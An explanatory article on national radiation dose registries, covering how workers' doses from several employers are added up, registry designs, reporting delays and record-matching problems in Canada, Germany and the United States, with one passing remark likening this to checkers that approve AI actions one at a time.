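# National radiation dose registries: adding up a worker's exposure across employers, and what this suggests for tracking AI systems

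## Why a worker's radiation dose must be added up across employers

A national radiation dose registry is a central database that collects workers' radiation doses from many employers and links them by person. It exists because the law limits how much radiation one person may receive at work in a given period, but the readings come separately from each hospital, mine or power station where that person works. If someone works at three sites in a year, the three sets of readings have to be combined to check their total dose against the limit.

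Ionising radiation, which includes X-rays, gamma rays and the particles that radioactive materials give off, has enough energy to knock electrons out of atoms. In living tissue, this can damage DNA. The *Occupational Radiation Protection Call-for-Action*, from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which writes the international safety standards in this field, describes the harm. Radiation burns the skin above a certain dose, so keeping people below that dose prevents burns. The long-term worry is cancer, which a higher dose makes more likely but not more severe.

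### A dose that adds

Adding doses up requires a common measure. A few minutes beside an X-ray tube and a lungful of radioactive dust put energy into different organs, by way of different kinds of radiation. Effective dose turns both into a single figure. A safety guide that the IAEA prepared with the International Labour Office sets out the calculation, which starts from the energy that each organ absorbs per kilogram:

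$$E = \sum_T w_T \sum_R w_R \, D_{T,R}$$

Here D is the energy that organ T absorbs from radiation of type R. The factor w_R allows for the type of radiation. It is 1 for gamma rays and 20 for alpha particles, which do far more damage for the same energy. The factor w_T allows for how readily the organ develops cancer. The organ factors sum to 1, so an even dose to the whole body counts in full, while a dose to one organ counts in part. The lungs have a factor of 0.12, so 10 units to the lungs alone add 1.2 units to the effective dose.

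The sievert is the unit of radiation dose. Doses at work are small, so they are usually given in millisieverts (mSv), or thousandths of a sievert. American rules use an older unit, the rem, which equals 10 mSv. Background radiation gives a person in Britain about 3 mSv a year, according to *IRR17 (12)*, a guide to the British regulations by the consultancy Ionactive.

Nobody can measure effective dose directly, since that would take a sensor in every organ. Workers wear a dosimeter, a badge or small electronic device that estimates the dose 10 mm below the surface of the body. For radiation from outside the body, this reading serves as the estimate of effective dose. The dosimeter doesn't measure the dose from radioactive material that the worker has breathed in or swallowed. A laboratory estimates how much went in by measuring the radiation coming out of the body or testing excretion samples.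 Such material can go on irradiating the body for years, and the convention is to count all of that future dose in the period of the intake. A worker's recorded dose at a single site may therefore be the sum of an external dose and an internal one.

### Why the total matters

Radiation protection uses the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to dose and that any dose, however small, adds some risk. If the model holds, 54 mSv carries the same added risk whether it comes from one employer or from three. By a common rule of thumb, the added risk of a fatal cancer is about 5 per cent per sievert, which is 0.09 per cent for a dose of 18 mSv and 0.27 per cent for three such doses.

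The evidence for the straight line comes mainly from higher doses. Among survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan, cancer rises in proportion to dose down to roughly 100 mSv. Below that, ordinary variation in cancer rates hides any effect there may be. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes this as a problem of signal and noise, because about 20 per cent of Americans die of solid cancers anyway. Among 1,000 workers who have each received 54 mSv, the rule of thumb predicts about three extra deaths on top of some 200, and chance alone can easily raise or lower the 200 by a dozen. A study of that size could neither confirm the three deaths nor rule them out.

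So the model is an extrapolation over most of the range of doses that radiation workers receive. In July 2026 the NRC questioned its accuracy at very low doses, but found no suitable replacement and proposed to keep using a linear model. The NRC also cites *Issues in Interpreting Epidemiologic Studies* (2020), which analyzed data on doses of 100 mSv or less and concluded that any threshold is no higher than 10 mSv.

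The need to record earlier doses doesn't depend much on the exact shape of the line relating dose to risk. If the risk curved upwards with accumulated dose, a worker's earlier doses would matter just as much, though the arithmetic would be harder. If there were a threshold on the accumulated dose, someone would still need the total to see whether the worker had passed it. Earlier doses would stop mattering only if the body completely repaired the effects of each small dose before the next one arrived.

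### The limit follows the person

Most countries base their dose limits on the recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists. ICRPaedia's *Dose limits*, the commission's reference page, gives the limit for workers as 20 mSv a year, averaged over defined five-year periods, with no single year above 50 mSv. A worker can therefore receive up to 100 mSv in a five-year period, and one who receives 50 mSv in the first year has 50 mSv left for the other four. Some countries are stricter about the single year. Britain's ordinary limit is 20 mSv a year, and an employer may use the five-year version only after showing that the annual limit is impracticable.

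The United States allows workers a higher dose than the ICRP recommends. The eCFR's *Occupational dose limits for adults* sets a limit of 5 rem (50 mSv) a year with no five-year average, so an American worker could lawfully receive 250 mSv over five years, compared with 100 mSv under the ICRP's limit. The difference dates from 1991, when the NRC was finishing an overhaul of its rules based largely on the ICRP's 1977 recommendations. The ICRP was then lowering its recommended limit from 50 mSv a year to an average of 20, but the NRC kept the higher limit, citing its regulatory experience. In 2012, NRC staff recommended work towards a lower limit, and the commissioners rejected the recommendation.

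The NRC chose the limit in its 1991 rules so that a worker's risk of dying from a radiation-induced cancer would roughly match the risk of death in industries without radiation. None of these limits separates safe doses from dangerous ones. The limits do not count normal local background radiation or any radiation the worker receives as a medical patient.

The dose limits all apply to the individual worker. The ICRP applies its limits to the sum of a worker's exposures, and the IAEA's guide likewise applies them to the total from all authorised activities. American law is the most explicit, requiring the organisation licensed to run a site (the licensee) to reduce the dose a worker may receive in the current year by whatever the worker has received "while employed by any other person".

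Licensees and public authorities usually assess and record workers' doses, according to the *Evaluation of occupational exposure to ionizing radiation* (2022) by the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR). A licensee has the readings from its own dosimeters. But American law requires it to reduce the dose it allows a worker by whatever the worker has already received that year while working for other employers, and that figure has to come from another organisation. For permanent staff with one employer, the figure is zero. The problem arises with itinerant workers, who work at sites run by someone other than their own employer. The IAEA has warned that these workers' cumulative doses sometimes go untracked.

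Suppose a worker takes jobs at three different sites in one year and receives 18 mSv at each. The annual limit is 20 mSv.

| Job | Dose at the site | Total for the year | Left under a 20 mSv limit | Left under the American 50 mSv limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 mSv | 18 mSv | 2 mSv | 32 mSv |
| Second | 18 mSv | 36 mSv | none (16 mSv over) | 14 mSv |
| Third | 18 mSv | 54 mSv | none (34 mSv over) | none (4 mSv over) |

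Each site's figure is under 20 mSv, so a manager who saw only that figure would call it lawful. But the worker has received 54 mSv in total, which exceeds the 20 mSv limit, the higher American limit and the ICRP's ceiling for any single year. If the second site had known about the first dose, it could have allowed only 2 mSv more. Under American rules, the third site could have allowed 14 mSv more if it had known about both earlier doses.

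The usual safeguards do not help here, because they also depend on knowing the worker's total dose. The IAEA's guide tells managers to review the exposure, consider restricting the worker's further dose, and notify the regulator when a worker passes 20 mSv in a year. If a worker exceeds a dose limit, the licensee must report it immediately. In the example, no site has a figure above 20 mSv, so no manager has a reason to do any of this.

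Few workers come near 18 mSv in a single job. The UN Information Service (2022), announcing the UN committee's latest evaluation, gave a worldwide average of about 1.2 mSv a year for 2010–2014, down from 1.8 mSv in the late 1990s. A worker could receive 1.2 mSv at each of a dozen jobs and stay within 20 mSv. The limits therefore constrain only a small part of the workforce, but a reading from one site can't identify those workers. Someone with 3 mSv on this month's badge may have arrived with no earlier dose or with 19 mSv, so doses must be added up for everyone who might work elsewhere.

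UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation, estimates that about 24 million workers are monitored worldwide. Of these, 12.6 million are exposed to natural sources of radiation, as coal miners and aircrew are, and 11.4 million to human-made ones. Not all of them wear badges, because some employers measure radiation in the workplace and assign doses from that. Countries also differ in whom they monitor and whether they record very small doses, which UNSCEAR says can bias comparisons between them.

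### Three ways of keeping the record

One person's doses can be combined in three basic ways. With employers' files, each employer keeps its own workers' dose records and passes them on when a later employer or the worker asks. A passbook is a personal document, on paper or electronic, that carries a worker's dose history from site to site. A central registry is a database, usually national, that collects doses from many employers and links them by person.

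The designs differ mainly in who has to act before the third site in the example learns of the first 36 mSv. If each employer keeps its own files, someone must know which earlier employers to ask, and those employers must answer. With a passbook, the worker carries the dose history, but it is current only up to the last entry. A registry needs no help from the previous employer at hiring, provided it has already received the earlier dose records and matched them to the right person.

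Countries can combine passbooks with a central register. In Slovakia, the central register of doses issues the passbook, according to a table of national passbooks from the Nuclear Institute. The IAEA encourages all its member states to have a national registry. Support for setting up registries was one of the actions that came out of a 2022 international conference in Geneva on protecting radiation workers.

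The same problem of totals arises for AI systems when a checker approves their actions one at a time.

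## Which workers move between employers, and how much dose they carry

For 2024, American licensees reported doses to the NRC for 90,579 people, 22,509 of whom had readings from two or more licensees. This group made up a quarter of the people and received about half of the total dose. The figures come from the NRC's annual report, *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors and Other Facilities 2024*, which calls these people transient individuals. The IAEA's term, itinerant worker, covers a slightly different group. A contractor who works at only one power station in a year is an itinerant worker but isn't among the 22,509, because only one licensee reported a dose.

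Contractors at nuclear plants, industrial radiographers and hospital staff may all work in several places. Who supplies their radiation badges varies between these groups, and this affects whether anyone already has a worker's total dose.

### Contractors at nuclear plants

A reactor has to stop for refuelling every 18 to 24 months. During the shutdown, workers open the reactor, inspect its pipes and make repairs that can't be made while it is running. This takes many more people than the plant normally employs, but only for a short time, so contractors supply crews who then go on to the next plant. The NRC's figures for 2024 cover 93 reactors, which would mean about 47 to 62 refuelling shutdowns a year.

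Most of these contractors bring no radiation source of their own, so their exposure comes from the plant. Some, such as cleaners and maintenance staff, may know little about radiation. The IAEA therefore makes the plant's management responsible for protecting them to the same standard as its own employees. The plant monitors them but only has to report the dose they receive on its own site, so someone who works at five plants in a year appears as five people in the raw national figures.

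Doses at American plants used to be much higher. In its report for 1995, the NRC reported an average collective dose per reactor site of 860 person-rem a year for 1973–1985 and 473 for 1986–1995. (Collective dose is the sum of everyone's doses, so 860 person-rem could be 860 people with 1 rem each.) Part of the earlier dose came from plant changes that the government required after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Plants in the 1970s and early 1980s also hired short-stay workers, nicknamed jumpers, for jobs such as repairing steam generators, where radiation was so strong that each person could stay only minutes. Sharing a job among many people keeps each of them under the limit at that plant, but it also means that more people have already received some dose and may take a similar job elsewhere.

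The average for a single reactor has since fallen from 199 person-rem in 1995 to 53 in 2024.

### Radiographers

Industrial radiographers look for cracks in metal by placing a sealed radioactive source, usually iridium-192 or cobalt-60, on one side of a weld and recording the gamma rays that come through on the other. Some work in a permanent building with thick shielding. Others take the source to pipelines, boilers or ships, where they rely mainly on distance and on a barrier that keeps other people away. On an oil platform or a raised tank, they may have little shielding and no room to stand back.

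Radiographers with a measurable dose at the 51 firms that reported to the NRC for 2024 averaged 0.50 rem (5 mSv), the highest average of any reporting group. Companies that make and distribute radioactive products had the next highest, at 0.19 rem. The radiographers' average has varied between 0.40 and 0.62 rem since 2014. The few who worked only at fixed locations averaged 0.04 rem in 2024, while those at firms licensed for one to five temporary job sites averaged 0.57 rem. Radiography firms sent in 102 of the 119 reports of 2 rem (20 mSv) or more.

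Yet few of the 22,509 people with readings from several licensees are radiographers. Reactor licensees reported 96 per cent of them. A radiographer may visit dozens of sites in a year, but usually uses the employer's source and badge. The employer is then the licensee, and its file already contains the total dose from all those sites.

That file becomes incomplete if the radiographer changes firms during the year. It may also be incomplete if the radiographer works inside a nuclear plant, where they receive radiation from both the firm's source and the reactor. The American count misses many such cases because most radiography firms hold state licenses and don't have to report to the NRC.

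### Staff with badges at several hospitals

Hospital staff receive radiation from X-ray machines, radioactive drugs, and patients who have been given those drugs. Some work at more than one hospital, and each hospital usually gives them a separate badge. In *Monitoring the Occupational Radiation Exposure of an Individual at Multiple Institutions*, Frye, Reynolds and colleagues (2022) reviewed the American rules and found no clear statement of who should add the readings together.

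Each licensee must subtract doses received at other employers from a worker's annual limit, but if someone works at two hospitals throughout the year, both have this duty at the same time and neither has the lead. Regulation is also divided between the NRC, which covers radioactive materials and sets an annual limit, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which covers X-ray machines and sets a limit of 1.25 rem a quarter. Suppose a technologist receives 0.7 rem from X-ray machines at each of two hospitals in the same quarter. The total of 1.4 rem is over the quarterly limit, but each hospital's badge records only 0.7 rem.

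Frye and colleagues also sent a survey to 300 radiation safety officers, who run radiation protection at their institutions. It included a question about whether they request dose reports for employees who work at multiple institutions. Fifty officers replied to the survey, and 26 of the 36 who answered this question said yes. Among those who had been at their institution for ten years or more, 14 of 16 said yes, compared with 12 of the other 20. The true share may be lower, because officers who care about the problem were probably more likely to reply. Officers who request a report also may not receive it.

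Some workers who move between employers have no dose readings to add up. In Britain, resident doctors, who are still in training, rotate between hospitals. In *A survey of UK standards of radiation protection amongst orthopaedic surgeons*, only 6 per cent of resident doctors reported having access to a dosimeter, compared with 32 per cent of consultants. A British employer may decide that staff don't need one if it expects them to receive less than 1 mSv a year. If these estimates are right, the missing doses are far too small to put anyone over the limit, but there are no badge readings to check the estimates against.

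American hospitals do not have to send workers' doses to the NRC each year, so someone who works only at hospitals is not counted among the 22,509, even if they wear more than one badge.

### Counting people instead of reports

For 2024, licensees sent the NRC 133,240 annual records, each covering one person at one licensee. Of these, 59,338 showed a measurable dose, and together they came to 6,816 person-rem. Dividing the total dose by the number of records gives the average that someone would get from the licensees' reports alone:

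$$\frac{6{,}816}{59{,}338} \approx 0.11 \text{ rem}$$

But those 59,338 records belonged to only 42,352 people. The NRC matched the records by identification number and added up each person's doses. The total dose stays the same, but there are fewer people to divide it by:

$$\frac{6{,}816}{42{,}352} \approx 0.16 \text{ rem}$$

The correction depends only on the average number of records with a measurable dose per person. In 2024 that number was 1.4, so the true average dose per person was 1.4 times the average per record. The average per record is never higher than the average per person, and it is lower if even one person has a measurable dose at two sites.

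The correction is larger for people who move between employers. These 22,509 people had 65,170 records, or about three each. Their average measurable dose was 0.10 rem per record and 0.21 rem per person. That is a doubling, though the NRC describes it as a 45 per cent increase. The 45 per cent figure matches the rise in the average for all workers, from 0.11 to 0.16 rem.

At reactors, people who worked for several licensees averaged 0.20 rem once each person's records were added together, more than twice the 0.09 rem average for everyone else. Their uncorrected average was only 0.10 rem per record, so moving between plants can misleadingly seem to have almost no effect on a worker's dose.

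The NRC has made the same correction for many years. *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors and Other Facilities 2008* (Lewis and Hagemeyer, 2010) gives the figures for 2008.

| Year | People with readings from two or more licensees | Average per record | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 17,153 | 0.26 rem (2.6 mSv) | 0.32 rem (3.2 mSv) |
| 2008 | 28,780 | 0.13 rem (1.3 mSv) | 0.18 rem (1.8 mSv) |
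| 2024 | 22,509 | 0.11 rem (1.1 mSv) | 0.16 rem (1.6 mSv) |

The average dose per person halved between 1995 and 2024, but adding up each person's records came to make a bigger difference to the average. The average per person was about 1.2 times the average per record in 1995, and about 1.4 times in 2008 and 2024. People who moved between employers made up 22 per cent of those with a measurable dose in 1995 and 38 per cent in 2024.

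For the dose limits, the number of people with high totals matters more than the average dose, and adding up each person's doses used to raise that number greatly. In 1995, reactor licensees' separate reports showed 130 people with more than 2 rem. After the NRC added up the doses by person, there were 713, so more than 580 people had passed 2 rem without any one licensee reporting that much for them. In 2024, the same step raised the number of people with 2 rem or more, across all kinds of licensee, from 119 to 130.

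An annual dose between 2 and 5 rem is lawful in the United States but would exceed Britain's ordinary limit. Adding up the records has revealed much less about breaches of the American limit. Between 1985 and 1995, the NRC found no one with a combined dose over 5 rem who hadn't already appeared in a licensee's own report. No one in the 2024 figures exceeded 5 rem. The NRC credited the industry's efforts to keep each worker's annual total below the limit. To do this, plants must learn of a worker's earlier doses before the work starts, because the national figures arrive after the year has ended. These findings cover only licensees that report to the NRC, so someone who also worked at a hospital or for a state-licensed firm could still have exceeded the limit.

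### Who is responsible for the total

The IAEA's *Radiation Protection of Itinerant Workers* (2015) deals with how to divide responsibility between the site's management, the worker's employer and the worker. The IAEA's safety guide sets out the main duties. Those that concern the worker's dose are as follows:

| Who | Duties |
|---|---|
| Site management | Obtain the worker's dose history before the work starts; protect visiting workers as well as its own staff; give the dose records for its site to the worker and the employer, where it is responsible for the exposure |
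| Employer | Supply the dose history; choose suitable workers for the job; make sure that each worker's record is kept up to date |
| Worker | Wear a dosimeter wherever the site's rules require it |

A self-employed contractor has the duties of both employer and worker.

Some of the other duties depend on whose radiation it is. If it comes from the site, as it does for a contract cleaner at a nuclear plant, the site is the licensee and the contractor is only an employer. If a radiographer brings a source to a factory, the radiographer's firm is the licensee, and the factory's management has to check that the firm has made the work safe. If the site and the contractor both have sources, both are licensees and have to agree on who does what. The IAEA recommends putting this agreement in the contract, including who supplies the dosimeters.

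American practice also makes the holder of the radiation source responsible for monitoring. The NRC's *Health Physics Questions and Answers* covers the case of a service company's representative who is exposed to a licensee's material while working at the licensee's site. The licensee must monitor the representative and keep the results. The results for someone who works at several sites are therefore spread across those sites.

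Each site may plan its work around a dose constraint, a ceiling it sets in advance for the dose from a particular source or job. The IAEA warns that a worker can stay below the constraint at every site and still exceed the annual limit. For example, a constraint of 5 mSv would be cautious for one job, but a worker who received 4.5 mSv at each of five sites would stay within it at every site and still receive 22.5 mSv for the year.

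The employer is supposed to notice this, because it has to keep the worker's record up to date. This works well if the worker stays with one contractor all year and every site sends its figures back. It works less well if the worker changes contractors partway through the year, since the new employer starts with only the history it can obtain. With subcontractors, the company that signed the contract with the site may not be the worker's employer. A self-employed worker has no separate employer to check the total, and stands to lose the most money by reaching the limit.

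The division fits least well when someone has two permanent jobs. A nurse with separate jobs at two hospitals is an employee at both, so the IAEA's definition of an itinerant worker doesn't apply. Each hospital is both the site and the employer, and each can carry out its duties on its own premises without learning the dose recorded on the nurse's other badge.

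## How a badge reading becomes part of one person's lifetime record

If the nurse with two hospital jobs worked in Canada, the readings from both badges should end up in one file. Canada has run a National Dose Registry since 1951, covering workplaces from nuclear power plants and uranium mines to hospitals and dental offices. Health Canada, the government department in charge of the registry, says on its *National Dose Registry* page that it holds files on about one million people. More than 170,000 of them are current workers, and the registry keeps the files of those who have left the workforce.

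An older version of Health Canada's page put the number of workers with records in its dose registry at over half a million. Its *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary* (2013) put it at more than 800,000, including about 152,000 current workers. Some records date from the 1940s, before the registry existed.

### From the badge to the registry

The readings in the registry come from licensed laboratories. The Government of Canada requires an organisation with a nuclear licence to use a licensed dosimetry service for any nuclear energy worker who is reasonably likely to receive more than 5 mSv in a year. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), which regulates the nuclear industry, licenses two kinds of service. According to its *Licensed dosimetry services*, commercial services work for outside clients and in-house services monitor an organisation's own employees and visitors.

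Health Canada runs one of the commercial services itself. The Government of Canada's *The Journey of a Dosimeter* (2023) follows the service's badges from assembly to re-use. The service handles more than 600,000 badges a year for over 100,000 workers at nearly 13,000 client organisations. Before a badge leaves the laboratory, machines assemble it, read its barcode and link the barcode to a named worker's details in a database. If two colleagues then swap badges by mistake, each one's dose goes into the other's file, and nobody can tell from the readings alone.

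The worker wears the badge for a set period, usually three months in Canada and shorter in high-risk jobs. European countries tend to use shorter periods. *Report on the outcome of the questionnaire* (2024), from HERCA, an association of European radiation protection authorities, covers a 2021 survey that 24 countries answered. The general period is one month in 11 of them. In another eight, it is one month for workers who may receive higher doses and three months for the rest.

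At the end of the period, the badges go back to the laboratory. Health Canada's badges contain a material that stores some of the energy radiation deposits in it. When the laboratory shines light on the material, the stored energy comes out as blue light, and the laboratory calculates the dose from its brightness. Another common type of badge releases its energy when heated. The laboratory can reread the first type to check a result, but not the second, because heating erases the signal.

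The badge has also picked up natural background radiation, both while the worker wore it and while it lay in storage or in the post. To allow for this, employers keep at least one control badge, which nobody wears, wherever they store the others. The laboratory can then subtract one reading from the other:

$$\text{dose from work} = \text{reading of worker's badge} - \text{reading of control badge}$$

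If the worker's badge reads 0.60 mSv and the control badge reads 0.20 mSv, the recorded dose is 0.40 mSv. The subtraction works only if the control badge has received nothing but background radiation. If someone leaves the control badge near a radioactive source and it reads 0.50 mSv, the recorded dose falls to 0.10 mSv, though the worker's actual dose is the same. The CNSC's *Dosimetry, Volume I* (2021), the regulator's guide to measuring workers' doses, says badges should never be stored near radioactive materials.

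Not all countries subtract background radiation. In 17 of the 24 countries in the HERCA survey, no legal rule recommends it, although some do it under technical guidelines. With a background of 0.20 mSv every three months, an uncorrected record would be 0.8 mSv too high after a year. That error is small compared with a limit of 20 mSv but large compared with the worldwide average of about 1.2 mSv, so it can distort comparisons between countries.

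The dosimetry service then sends the result to the registry. Each service's licence states how often it must report, and Canadian law sets no single interval.

### What the file contains

The Government of Canada's *Radiation Protection Regulations* (2021) list what a dosimetry service must file for each nuclear energy worker:

- given names, surname and any previous surname
- Social Insurance Number, which the Canadian government uses to identify people for tax and benefits
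- gender and job category
- date, province and country of birth
- exposure to the decay products of radon, a radioactive gas that miners in particular breathe in
- effective dose, and equivalent dose, which is the dose to one part of the body, such as the skin or hands

Half the items on this list identify the worker, while the job category lets the registry compare doses between occupations.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has tried to make such records comparable between countries because, according to its standard *Radiological protection* (ISO 24426:2023), national formats differ so much that international descriptions of the statistics are often incomplete or inaccurate. The standard describes a typical national register as holding personal, employment and dose data. It provides common lists of industries and occupations and an example dose record. It also has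 separate headings for the main routes of exposure, which are external radiation, cosmic radiation received by aircrew, radon, and other radioactive material inside the body.

Canada's registry receives annual doses from each organisation that monitored a worker, according to *Exposure to protracted low-dose ionizing radiation and incident dementia*, a study of nuclear power workers in Ontario. The lifetime total is the sum of these entries. A one-year or five-year total also depends on when the period begins, and Health Canada offers employers two ways to calculate it.

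The registry's general form adds up the previous five calendar years. The other form follows the CNSC's rules and uses fixed five-year blocks, starting in 2001. Suppose a worker received 30 mSv in each of 2024 and 2025, and an employer asks for the record early in 2026. The general form covers 2021–2025 and gives 60 mSv. The CNSC form gives a five-year total of zero because a new block began on 1 January 2026. Both totals are correct, but an employer who ordered the wrong form could turn away a worker who is well below the current limit or overlook a recent history of high doses.

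The two forms can also assign the same badge reading to different years. The general form uses the year the worker started wearing the badge, so the whole dose from a badge worn from December to February counts towards the earlier year.

### What happens when a total is over the limit

Health Canada tells the CNSC whenever a record shows that a nuclear energy worker has exceeded a dose limit. The CNSC can then check that the licensee has taken the action the law requires. The registry doesn't order anyone to stop work. Germany's register also has the duty of monitoring compliance with the limits, according to FIM-Portal's *Strahlenschutzregister Auskunft*, an official description of the service.

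The ISO standard describes the same division of labour. A typical register notifies the regulator and the licensee of overexposures and supplies dose histories to help them plan work. The standard's list of functions doesn't include approving a worker for a job in advance, which remains the decision of the people who run the site.

A notice of this kind may keep the worker away from further radiation for the rest of the year, and it may expose a fault at the site that would have harmed others. But it can't undo the dose, and the worker may have received more by the time it arrives.

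### How far the register lags behind the worker

A dose appears in the register only after the worker finishes the wearing period, the employer returns the badge, and the laboratory reads it and reports the result. A dose received on the first day of a three-month period stays unknown for at least three months unless the worker also carries an electronic dosimeter or the employer sends the badge back early.

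The earlier example of a worker who receives 18 mSv at each of three jobs shows how this affects the total. Suppose the jobs run from January to March, April to June and July to September, the dose is spread evenly over the nine months, and each reading reaches the register one month after its wearing period ends.

| Date | Dose received so far | Register with three-month badges | Register with one-month badges | Register with one report a year |
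|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | 18 mSv | 0 mSv | 12 mSv | 0 mSv |
| 1 July | 36 mSv | 18 mSv | 30 mSv | 0 mSv |
| 1 October | 54 mSv | 36 mSv | 48 mSv | 0 mSv |

With three-month badges, the register shows only the dose from the first job when the third job starts on 1 July. A manager who relied on it would think the worker had 32 mSv left under the American limit of 50 mSv, when the true figure was 14 mSv. One-month badges reduce the error, but the register still shows only 48 mSv on 1 October, after the worker has already passed 50 mSv.

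The last column shows the American case, the NRC's Radiation Exposure Information and Reporting System (REIRS). NRC's *Radiation Exposure Information and Reporting System (REIRS) for Radiation Workers* describes the register as covering workers at certain NRC-licensed sites. Licensees report each year's doses by 30 April of the following year, so a dose received on 2 January 2025 might not have reached the register until 30 April 2026, almost 16 months later. NRC's *Disclaimer and Limitations of REIRS Database* states that the register has no doses for the current year. It therefore can't be used to predict and prevent an overexposure in that year.

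From 1969 to 1994, American licensees had to send in a person's record when that person's employment ended. This worked for people who changed jobs, but the register could miss those who stayed with one employer for decades. In 1994, when annual reports replaced this system, the NRC also asked licensees for the records of people who had never left. Most reactor licensees supplied them, and the register for those years is more complete for reactors than for other workplaces.

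Sites therefore use other instruments to control a worker's dose from day to day. A direct-reading dosimeter shows the dose as it builds up, and many models sound an alarm at a chosen level. Nuclear plants and radiographers have used these devices for years, often alongside the badge that the laboratory reads. The CNSC notes that the electronic reading doesn't normally become the official dose, but may if the badge is lost or damaged. Whoever sets the alarm still needs to know how much dose the worker has already received elsewhere.

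### Whether registers bring doses down

Doses have fallen in several countries that keep registers, though the registers may not be the cause. In South Korea, one register opened in 1984 and covers nuclear plants, industry and research, among other fields. *Radiation-related occupational cancer and its recognition criteria in South Korea* reports that average doses have declined steadily since then, to about 1 mSv a year or less in most groups. The exception was workers in non-destructive testing, which includes industrial radiography. Their average was between 2.37 and 3.87 mSv a year in the latest five years of the data.

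The timing is consistent with registers reducing doses, but the differences between groups suggest that working conditions matter more. The radiographers were in the same register as everyone else and still had the highest doses. Doses at American reactors fell steeply after 1995, but the national register received its figures only after each year had ended, so warnings from the register could not have reduced doses during the year.

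An average dose can also fall without any worker receiving less radiation. If 100 workers average 2 mSv and their employer starts monitoring another 100 who receive almost nothing, the average drops to about 1 mSv. Canada's count of current workers rose from about 152,000 in 2013 to more than 170,000, so a change in who wears a badge could affect its averages too.

A register may still help indirectly. The Australian Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety Agency reports in *The Australian National Radiation Dose Register* that it uses its register to compare doses between work practices and to judge how well protection programmes work. An employer who learns that workers at similar firms receive half the dose has a reason to look for the cause. To measure this effect, researchers would need to compare similar workplaces with and without a register, or track what employers did after seeing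 the figures. A downward trend in the register's own data wouldn't be enough, because better shielding, shorter jobs or remote tools could also have caused it.

### Matching a reading to the right person

A worker's lifetime total can be wrong even when every badge reading is correct, because the register may put a reading in the wrong file. Splitting one person's doses between two files makes each total too low, and merging two people's doses into one file makes the total too high.

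Suppose the worker in the three-job example marries and changes surname before the third job. If the register opens a second file under the new name, one file shows 36 mSv and the other 18 mSv. Neither exceeds the American limit of 50 mSv, although the worker has received 54 mSv. If the register instead merges the files of two people who have the same name and 15 mSv each, they appear as one person with 30 mSv, and a regulator with a 20 mSv limit would investigate an overexposure that never happened.

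Germany's register receives about four million new records a year, some from dosimetry services and some from passbooks. Until the end of 2018, it matched them to workers using only personal details, including names, sex, and date and place of birth. Germany's Federal Office for Radiation Protection (BfS) says in *Information on the new legal requirements in occupational radiation protection* that marriages, divorces, spelling mistakes and missing details made errors inevitable, and that these errors could lead to wrong annual and lifetime doses. The BfS counted about 422,000 monitored people in 2023, which works out at more than nine records per person per year. If only one record in a thousand were misplaced, that would be about 4,000 a year.

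Germany had no legal basis under its data protection rules for giving each worker a unique number, although other European countries already used one. A new Radiation Protection Act provided that basis, and since 31 December 2018 everyone in the register has needed a radiation register number, called an SSR number after the register's German name, *Strahlenschutzregister*.

The number comes from the worker's social security number and personal details. The BfS's *The SSR Number* explains the procedure:

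1. The employer enters the worker's social security number, names, name at birth, and date and place of birth in a web portal.
2. The BfS puts these details through an irreversible cryptographic process, which produces the SSR number.
3. The BfS deletes the social security number at once. Nobody can work it out from the SSR number.
4. The employer receives the SSR number with a certificate and must give the certificate to the worker.

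The SSR number lets the register identify a worker over time without keeping a number that the worker also uses for a pension or health insurance. The worker shows the same SSR number to later employers, according to the *FAQ SSR-Nummer* (2019) from MPA NRW, a state testing office in North Rhine-Westphalia that runs a dosimetry service.

The register links the number to the worker's birth name and date of birth, which don't change on marriage. Only the register may correct these three items. According to MPA NRW's *Pflichtdaten nach StrlSchG* (2025), dosimetry services no longer can, even if the employer misspelled the birth name in the original application. Checking all three makes it harder to record a dose in the wrong person's file, but if the worker's details are incomplete, the dosimetry service may have a valid dose that it can't send to the register. In January 2025 there was no binding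 deadline for reporting such gaps, but MPA NRW expected a three-month limit, counted from the first dose that could not be sent.

Canada's registry identifies workers by a government number, names and birth details. It also asks for any previous surname, so a clerk can search under the old name if a worker changed it at marriage. Health Canada's *Instructions for completing the Employee's Dose History Summary (EDHS) Request Form* tell employers to give the name and Social Insurance Number exactly as they appear on the worker's card. If they don't match, the registry may delay or reject the request.

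American licensees must record a unique identifier and date of birth for each person. Most people have a Social Security number, but for someone who has none or can't supply it, the NRC tells licensees to enter the identifier type as "OTH", for other. If two licensees chose different numbers for the same person, the register might not connect their records. That person would then be missing from the NRC's count of people with readings from several licensees.

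The same page warns about typing errors. Licensees can submit an electronic file after a program checks its format. Some send scanned forms or paper instead, and staff have to type in the figures and compare them with the originals. The program can catch a missing birth date, but an identification number with two swapped digits may still look valid.

Australia's register identifies workers by full name, date of birth, sex and employee number. An employee number works well inside one firm but normally changes with the employer, so linking a worker's records across employers depends mostly on name and date of birth.

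Foreign workers are even harder to match to a single record. Germany accepts a foreign identification number if it belongs to only one person and stays the same for their whole working life, as a national identity or social security number usually does. If the worker has neither a German nor a suitable foreign number, the BfS may create an SSR number from personal details alone, so spelling can again cause some difficulty.

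A worker without a national identity number may be left out of a country's register. Iceland told the HERCA survey that it registers aircrew doses only for people with an Icelandic identity number. Canada records the doses that foreign workers receive there, so that dosimetry services can meet their legal duty, but leaves those doses out of its statistical analyses. Doses that workers receive abroad are less certain to reach the register in their own country. Of the 24 countries in the survey, 18 said they track workers across borders with passbooks, and one of these requires the employer to report the foreign dose to the national register.

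In Germany, firefighters and other emergency workers, including volunteers, need an SSR number only if they exceed a threshold during an operation, such as an effective dose of 1 mSv. Their employer or organisation then has to apply for a number so that the dose can be entered in the register.

### Whose figure prevails

Registers and employers sometimes hold different figures for the same dose. In the United States, the employer's figure normally takes precedence, because the NRC requires licensees to keep the legal record of each person's dose. Anyone who finds a missing or wrong entry can send a correction to the register's manager.

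This makes sense for a single dose, because the register holds a copy and the licensee is closer to the original reading. It is less helpful for a total, because a licensee's record of doses at its own site can't show whether the register has put the worker's doses from other sites in the right file.

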